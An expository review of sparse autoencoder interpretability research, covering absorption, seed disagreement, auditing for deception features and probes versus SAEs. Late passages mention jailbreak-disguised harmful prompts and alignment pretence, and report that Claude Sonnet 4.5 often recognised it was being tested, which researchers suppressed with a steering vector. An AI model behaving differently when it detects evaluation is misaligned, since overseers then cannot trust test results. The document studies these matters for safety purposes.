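In SynthSAEBench, BatchTopK and especially Matryoshka autoencoders had more dead latents when trained with 15 active latents, less than half the true number, even with an auxiliary loss to revive them. These latents activated occasionally, but too rarely to count as alive. In a language model, such a latent might represent a rare concept. Here even the rarest feature should be active about once in 2,000 examples, so a latent that almost never activates can't be tracking any feature properly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso take this as a sign that training had settled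 into poor local optima. A separate auxiliary loss for each nested part of the Matryoshka dictionary reduced the number of these latents but didn't eliminate them.

Nobody knows the correct number of active latents for a real model, so *Sparse but Wrong* proposes an indirect measure, the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder columns. Latents that mix the same features overlap more, and in the synthetic data the average was lowest at the correct sparsity. On Gemma 2 2B, the sparsity selected by this measure coincided with the best sparse-probing results. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude from this that most commonly used SAEs have too few active latents. That is a broad conclusion to draw from an indirect measure, though the sparse-probing results give it some independent support.

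### What artificial data leave out

These synthetic tests all assume that activations are sparse sums of fixed directions. They include nothing like the circle on which Llama seems to place the days of the week. Such concepts may also have no single correct number of active latents.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their benchmark a lower-bound test. They argue that an SAE that fails when its assumptions hold by construction is unlikely to work on a language model. The argument is reasonable as long as the artificial data aren't harder than real activations in some other way. They chose the amount of overlap to resemble a billion features in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B, but nobody knows how many features that model has, how strongly they are correlated or how deep their hierarchies are.

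The benchmark reproduces several patterns seen on language models. For example, Matryoshka autoencoders do well at probing but reconstruct poorly. This makes the artificial data more credible, but data built on different assumptions might produce the same patterns. A high score would show that an SAE can recover the kind of features built into the data, but it wouldn't establish that a language model contains such features.

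## What disagreement implies for treating features as ground truth

Changing either the seed or the number of latents can produce a different dictionary from the same activations. If a model had one true list of features, a larger dictionary should contain everything in a smaller one, plus features the smaller one had no room for. Leask and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small with L1 autoencoders of eight sizes, each twice as large as the last. They found that larger dictionaries add missing features but also replace existing latents with narrower or more complicated ones.

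### Moving latents between dictionaries

In a method called stitching, a researcher adds the contribution of one latent from a larger dictionary to a smaller dictionary's reconstruction and measures the error again. If the error falls, the latent carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it rises, the smaller dictionary already had that information, and the reconstruction now contains it twice.

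Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, an informal account of the same line of work, give the counts for adding each latent of a 1,536-latent dictionary to one with 768:

| Closest decoder match in the smaller dictionary | Latents | Error falls | Error rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or below ("novel") | 657 | 628 | 29 |
| Above 0.7 ("reconstruction") | 879 | 281 | 598 |

One novel latent responds to the phrase "make sure". The closest direction in the smaller dictionary has a cosine similarity of only 0.35 and responds to words like "suggest" and "note". Both dictionaries reconstruct text with "make sure" worse than other text, but the error increases about twice as much in the smaller one. Adding all 657 novel latents to the smaller dictionary cut its error by almost 10%, roughly half the gap between the two dictionaries. The smaller dictionary's error therefore came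 partly from missing features, not only from representing the right features too coarsely.

The cutoff of 0.7 separates the two groups imperfectly, since about a third of the reconstruction latents also reduced the error. Leask and colleagues had to lower it to 0.4 for two Gemma Scope dictionaries, because latents with a match above 0.4 tended to duplicate information. In a comparison between seeds on a model like Gemma, two latents with a similarity of 0.5 may therefore carry much of the same information and still count as unshared.

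### Splitting and composition

The reconstruction latents in a larger dictionary represent the same information differently. The best-known pattern is feature splitting. For example, Bussmann and Leask found a latent for weekdays in the dictionary of 768 latents and separate latents for Monday, Tuesday and so on in one of 49,152. The weekday latent's direction was close to the average of the single-day directions. "Weekday" and "Tuesday" are both sensible concepts, so this example gives no reason to prefer either dictionary.

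Some latents in the larger dictionaries instead resembled several latents in the smaller one, which suggests that they are combinations of those latents. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with coloured shapes. A small dictionary could represent three colours and three shapes with six latents, and a blue square would activate two of them. A larger dictionary could have one latent for each of the nine combinations, so a blue square would activate only one.

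A larger dictionary can reduce the sparsity penalty by using single latents for combinations of features. Suppose that "blue" and "square" have perpendicular directions and strength 1. With separate latents, the L1 penalty on a blue square is $1 + 1 = 2$. A combined latent points along the sum of the two directions, which has length $\sqrt{2}$, so it gives the same reconstruction with an activation of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ and a 29% lower penalty. The penalty is lower even if colour and shape vary independently. With enough spare latents, training will therefore favour combinations over the simpler features that make them up, and enlarging the dictionary makes this worse.

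To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder, a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder columns of a GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 "meta-latents" and used an average of four to reconstruct each column. It broke down the latent for Albert Einstein into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

A language model that was given the explanations of a latent's meta-latents picked that latent's own explanation from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of about the same size. Replacing the meta-SAE's directions with the closest ones from that dictionary, and retraining its encoder, made its reconstructions only slightly worse.

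These results show that many latents have meaningful parts, but they are weaker evidence that the latents are nothing more than those parts. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder columns, and the rest may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. The multiple-choice test was fairly easy because its wrong answers were random latents. A model could also have a separate feature for Einstein whose direction lies near those of related concepts, and a meta-SAE would find the same parts in it.

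### Absorption

Splitting and composition leave every latent with a clear meaning. Absorption is more troublesome, because a latent that seems to have a clear meaning fails to activate on some of the inputs it should cover. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) traced this to hierarchical features, where one feature is present only if another is. For example, every occurrence of "short" is also a word that starts with S.

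Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption with four perpendicular features and an autoencoder with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder learned all four perfectly. When one feature (the child) occurred only together with another (the parent), the parent's latent stopped activating whenever the child was present, and the child's latent took on the directions of both. The reconstruction stayed perfect. As with blue squares, this happens because one active latent replaces two. They also prove that absorption lowers the loss in this setting.

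The paper's main example from a language model is a Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. One latent activates on most tokens that start with S, but not on "short", which has its own latent. The "short" latent points only slightly along the "starts with S" direction (a cosine similarity of 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's), but it activates about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of that direction. Removing the "short" latent damaged the model's ability to name the word's first letter. When the researchers first subtracted the "starts with S" component from the latent, removing the rest of the latent had little effect. The "short" latent was therefore carrying the first-letter information in place of the "starts with S" latent.

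Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Their measure probably underestimates how often absorption occurs, because it counts only clear cases, where the main latent doesn't activate and a single other latent accounts for most of the effect.

### What disagreement rules out

Two runs on Pythia shared only 42% of their features, so either the model has no single true list of features or training doesn't find it. Training can fail even when a true list exists. In the four-feature example, the autoencoder was exactly the right size but settled on latents that differed from the true features. In Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic data, where features occurred with unequal frequencies, three of the four types of SAE missed over 90% of the true features. Training could miss a language model's true features just as badly,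 so disagreement alone can't show that no such features exist.

Having too few latents makes runs disagree only if several dictionaries of that size are about equally good or if some runs don't reach the best one. Otherwise, every run would find the same dictionary and leave out the same features.

The evidence against a single list of features comes more from comparing dictionaries of different sizes than from comparing runs of the same size. On GPT-2, L1 dictionaries of the same size agreed closely, but the features changed with the size. A larger dictionary can always reconstruct at least as well, so the loss doesn't determine a size and the researcher has to choose one. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size gives a unique and complete dictionary of atomic features, but they leave open whether another method could find one.

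Disagreement between runs is an argument only against treating the whole list of features as ground truth, not against every feature on it. In the 96-run study on GPT-2, about half of the features recurred in nearly every run, and disagreement over the other features is not evidence against the recurring ones.

### Three explanations for the unmatched latents

Researchers have suggested three explanations for a latent that other runs lack. It may represent a real feature that those runs missed because the model has more features than one dictionary can hold. It may be one of several directions that could describe a subspace every run covers. Or it may be an artefact of its starting weights and correspond to nothing in the model.

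The explanations lead to different predictions:

| | Larger pool | Different bases for a subspace | Artefacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training more seeds | New concepts, until the pool runs out | New directions, but few new dimensions | New directions without end |
| Adding an unmatched latent to another run | Error falls on inputs with that concept | Error rises, because the information is already there | Little or no improvement |
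| Removing a latent from its own run | Damage on inputs with that concept | Damage, unless related latents are refitted | Little damage |

The Pythia runs do not fit a simple version of the pool explanation, in which every run draws its 32,768 latents at random from a pool of equally likely features. For two runs to share 42% of their latents, the pool would need about 78,000 features (32,768 / 0.42), but the nine runs contain about 100,000 latents that no other run matched. A pool could still explain the results if it were much larger and some features were far more likely to be learned than others, which is plausible given how much concepts vary in frequency.

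The idea that each run draws its features from a larger shared pool suggests that larger dictionaries should agree more, since each would hold a larger share of the pool. Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries agreed less, but theirs were probably further from convergence, which may explain the result. Many latents with no match in another run have clear meanings, which supports the pool explanation, though many latents from autoencoders trained on a random network also have clear meanings.

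Unstable features on GPT-2 span much the same dimensions in every run, which suggests that the runs find different bases for the same space. Removing these features worsened the model's predictions much less than removing stable features did, which suggests that they are artefacts. Both explanations could be right, since training only weakly favours one basis over another when the directions matter little. Different latents in one dictionary may also need different explanations.

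Stitching could help separate the explanations. So far researchers have mainly used it between dictionaries of different sizes, but it would also work between two seeds. If adding one run's unmatched latents to the other run's dictionary mostly reduced its error, as "make sure" did for the smaller GPT-2 dictionary, that would favour the pool explanation. If adding them mostly raised the error, that would favour the explanation that the runs found different bases. The result might be hard to interpret for latents with very small effects, which are common among the unstable ones.

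### Runs can agree and be wrong

Runs can agree on a feature for reasons other than its being real, such as a shared initialisation or a bias in the objective. In synthetic data, SAEs with too few active latents would all mix features in the same way. Absorption could also produce agreement. In the four-feature example, it lowers the loss, so every run that minimises the loss will absorb the parent feature in the same way. Their dictionaries would then have a PW-MCC of 1, a perfect match.

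Even a comparison with the true features might not reveal the problem. The child's latent points along the sum of two perpendicular directions of equal length, so its cosine similarity with the true child feature is $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$, just above the usual threshold of 0.7. The other three decoder columns are correct, so the average similarity would be about 0.93. The main fault is that the parent's latent does not activate on inputs where its feature is present, and the decoder directions barely show this.

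On real models, SAEs trained from different seeds may absorb different words, so absorption could cause some disagreement as well as some false agreement. The runs also share their training text, so a feature that recurs may reflect regularities in the text more than anything the model computes. But SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights are unstable, which suggests that shared text doesn't fully explain why features recur.

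Recurrence across runs is therefore good evidence that a latent is not an accident of one run's starting weights. To show that the model uses the feature, researchers need to intervene, as they did when they removed the "starts with S" component from the latent for "short" and measured the effect.

### Does a dictionary have to be unique?

Paulo and Belrose conclude that the output of an SAE is best seen as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space. They compare finding features to dividing the space into categories, which researchers can then divide further. On this view, it is fine for two runs to divide the space differently, as long as each division is useful for something.

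Song and colleagues think it is too early to give up on consistency, which they say science requires. Their strongest argument is that if one group reports that a particular latent takes part in a circuit, another group should be able to train its own SAE and find that latent again. They also consider SAEs trained on private data, where outsiders can see the explanations but not the text behind them. Outsiders would have more reason to trust a feature that recurs across runs, because it is more likely to reflect a stable pattern in the data.

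The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because one is about what a dictionary is and the other is about what researchers should measure and report. A decomposition can be one of several and still be reproducible, just as people who use the same convention for map coordinates get the same numbers. But Song and colleagues go further and write that steering, unlearning and removing features already assume consistent features. Some uses do depend on consistency, but others need only a latent whose effect someone has measured.

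Leask and colleagues advise trying dictionaries of several sizes on the task at hand. In their tests on eight classification datasets, accuracy varied irregularly with dictionary size, and the pattern differed between datasets. If SAEs are judged by their usefulness, however, they also have to be compared with simpler methods that do the same job.

### Claims that a feature is absent

Claims that a model lacks some feature, or doesn't use it on a given input, require the most from a dictionary. The dictionary must be complete, and each latent must activate whenever its concept is present. Elhage and colleagues' original hope of enumerating all of a model's features depends on such claims.

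An auditor who finds no active latent for deception could be wrong to conclude that the model is not representing deception. The dictionary may have no such latent, although a larger dictionary or one trained with another seed would. The concept may be spread over several latents with other labels. Or a latent for deception may exist but fail to activate.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often latents fail in this last way. They took passages that activate a latent, had a language model write ten similar ones and checked how many of these also activated it. In a Gemma Scope dictionary of about a million latents, 1,347 of those they tested had a very accurate explanation. Of these, 82 activated on at most half of the new passages, including 23 that activated on at most a fifth. Human judges rated 79% of the passages that had failed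 to activate a latent as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% for genuine examples, so poor imitations can't explain most of the failures.

The failure rate was only 6%, but the test left out many latents that might have done worse. Tian and colleagues tested only latents that had at least 15 activating examples in 2 million tokens and also activated on shortened passages. About 79% of the latents in dictionaries of this size didn't qualify, and these would have included the rare latents that matter most to an auditor. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries got wider, so widening a dictionary to cover more concepts makes its latents less reliable on average.

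Training with more seeds recovers only some of the missing features. If a concept has a 20% chance of getting a latent in each run, ten runs will all miss it about 11% of the time ($0.8^{10}$). If the concept is too rare for any dictionary of that size to learn, or if every run absorbs it in the same way, extra seeds won't help. Failing to find a latent that responds to deception is therefore weak evidence that the model has no such feature, though finding one is useful evidence that it does.

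### Circuit explanations

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, describe what a dictionary needs for circuits built from its latents to explain a model. It should cover all the relevant concepts, with latents and concepts matched one-to-one. It should have no dead latents, and only a few latents should be active on any input, because people can't understand an explanation with a thousand parts.

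If two dictionaries met these conditions for the same set of concepts, their latents would have to represent the same things, even though agreement between seeds is not one of the conditions. The set of concepts depends on how finely one wants to explain the model, so researchers could agree on a level of detail and then check whether runs are consistent at that level.

Zhang and Wang also found that latents with the largest share of activation tend to be less interpretable and to have more near-copies in the dictionary. The ten most frequently active latents accounted for a median of 7.8% of total activation on an input, and over 30% in some SAEs. Average scores over all latents give these latents very little weight, although they appear in a large share of circuits. Near-copies can also divide one concept's effect among several latents, making each look unimportant.

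How much it matters that dictionaries differ depends on the claim. The claim that removing certain latents lowers the probability of an answer describes an experimental result, which remains true even if training with another seed produces different latents. It is a stronger claim that the model reaches the answer by way of the concepts those latents represent, because this treats the latents as the model's own steps. For a question about Einstein, one dictionary might give a circuit with a single Einstein latent, and a smaller one a circuit with latents for scientists and Germany. Both could predict the results of interventions equally well. Anyone who makes the stronger claim should at least check that the same circuit appears with another seed and another dictionary size.

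Absorption leaves gaps in circuits. An explanation of how Gemma spells words would include the "starts with S" latent but would be wrong for "short" unless it also included that word's own latent. The full circuit may need many more latents than you would expect from its simplest examples.

### Steering and detection

Steering doesn't require a unique or complete dictionary. If adding a direction makes the model more polite, the direction is useful for that purpose even if no other run contains it. The direction's label is less reliable than its effect, so anyone who retrains the SAE has to find and test the direction again.

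Removing a concept is harder because it means switching off every latent that carries it. Switching off the "starts with S" latent does not remove the information that "short" starts with S. Suppressing latents to unlearn dangerous knowledge could fail in the same way, even if it works on common examples.

A detector can also work without a unique dictionary, as long as one latent or a small group of them responds to the right inputs, which researchers can measure with labelled examples. The usual alternative is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the subject model's activations with such examples. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a comparison of the two methods for recognising harmful requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

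The training set had about 4,000 prompts, some disguised with jailbreaks (text meant to get around a model's safety training), and the test sets included other datasets and other jailbreaks. Linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the new kinds of prompt. The best single latent couldn't fit even the training data. A classifier on about 20 latents could, and did well on similar prompts, but was clearly worse on the new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Probes trained on the SAE's reconstruction were also worse on the new prompts than probes trained on the original activations, which suggests the SAE had lost relevant information altogether.

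Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that SAEs sometimes beat other methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods did not consistently improve results. When a researcher has labelled examples of a concept, a probe is usually the better tool, and it doesn't depend on whether a particular SAE learned the concept.

### Google DeepMind's change of priorities

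After these results, the team that built Gemma Scope gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority. Smith and colleagues write that the harmful-request experiment would not have been enough by itself to change their priorities. Other groups' negative results on probing, unlearning and steering also influenced them, as did the small number of known tasks where SAEs beat a good baseline. They argue that if SAEs were a major advance, such tasks should not be so hard to find.

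They had also lost confidence in the original aim of finding a canonical set of true concepts. They think current SAEs are clearly far from that aim, and that it is unclear whether such concepts exist. They say some flaws may never be fully fixed, such as absorption and weak activations that don't seem to mean anything. But they add that many safety goals don't require the true features. For example, a decent approximation of a model's computation might be enough to find out whether it is only pretending to be aligned.

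Smith and colleagues still expected SAEs to be useful for investigating puzzling behaviour. They had found them helpful for spotting flaws in their own data, such as formatting that differed between harmful and harmless prompts. They suggested that future work should focus more on the limits of SAEs and on cheaper training, and less on small improvements in reconstruction at a given sparsity.

By December 2025 the team had a clearer view of where SAEs help. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, said in a talk that SAEs are "actually pretty great" for suggesting explanations researchers had not thought of, but work less well than probes and steering vectors when the concept is known in advance (transcript in Nanda (2025), *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*). *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the post behind the talk, recommends trying the simplest methods first and using more complex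 ones only if those fail. Google DeepMind continued to supply SAEs to others, releasing Gemma Scope 2 later that month, even though it had made SAE research a lower priority.

Nanda's leading example of useful interpretability comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour, but it had often recognised that it was being tested. By his account, Anthropic succeeded by taking the difference between the model's activations on prompts such as "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user", and subtracting it while the model ran. The model then seemed to stop treating the evaluation as a test. Such a vector comes directly from the model's activations, so its direction doesn't depend on an autoencoder's seed.

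Seed dependence does little harm when researchers use latents to generate hypotheses and check each one by other means. A second seed may even help, because latents learned in only one run can lead researchers to explanations they would not have found from the other. Seed dependence becomes dangerous when researchers treat a latent's label as sufficient evidence, for instance when an audit cites a "deception" feature without testing what the latent does or whether it appears in another run.
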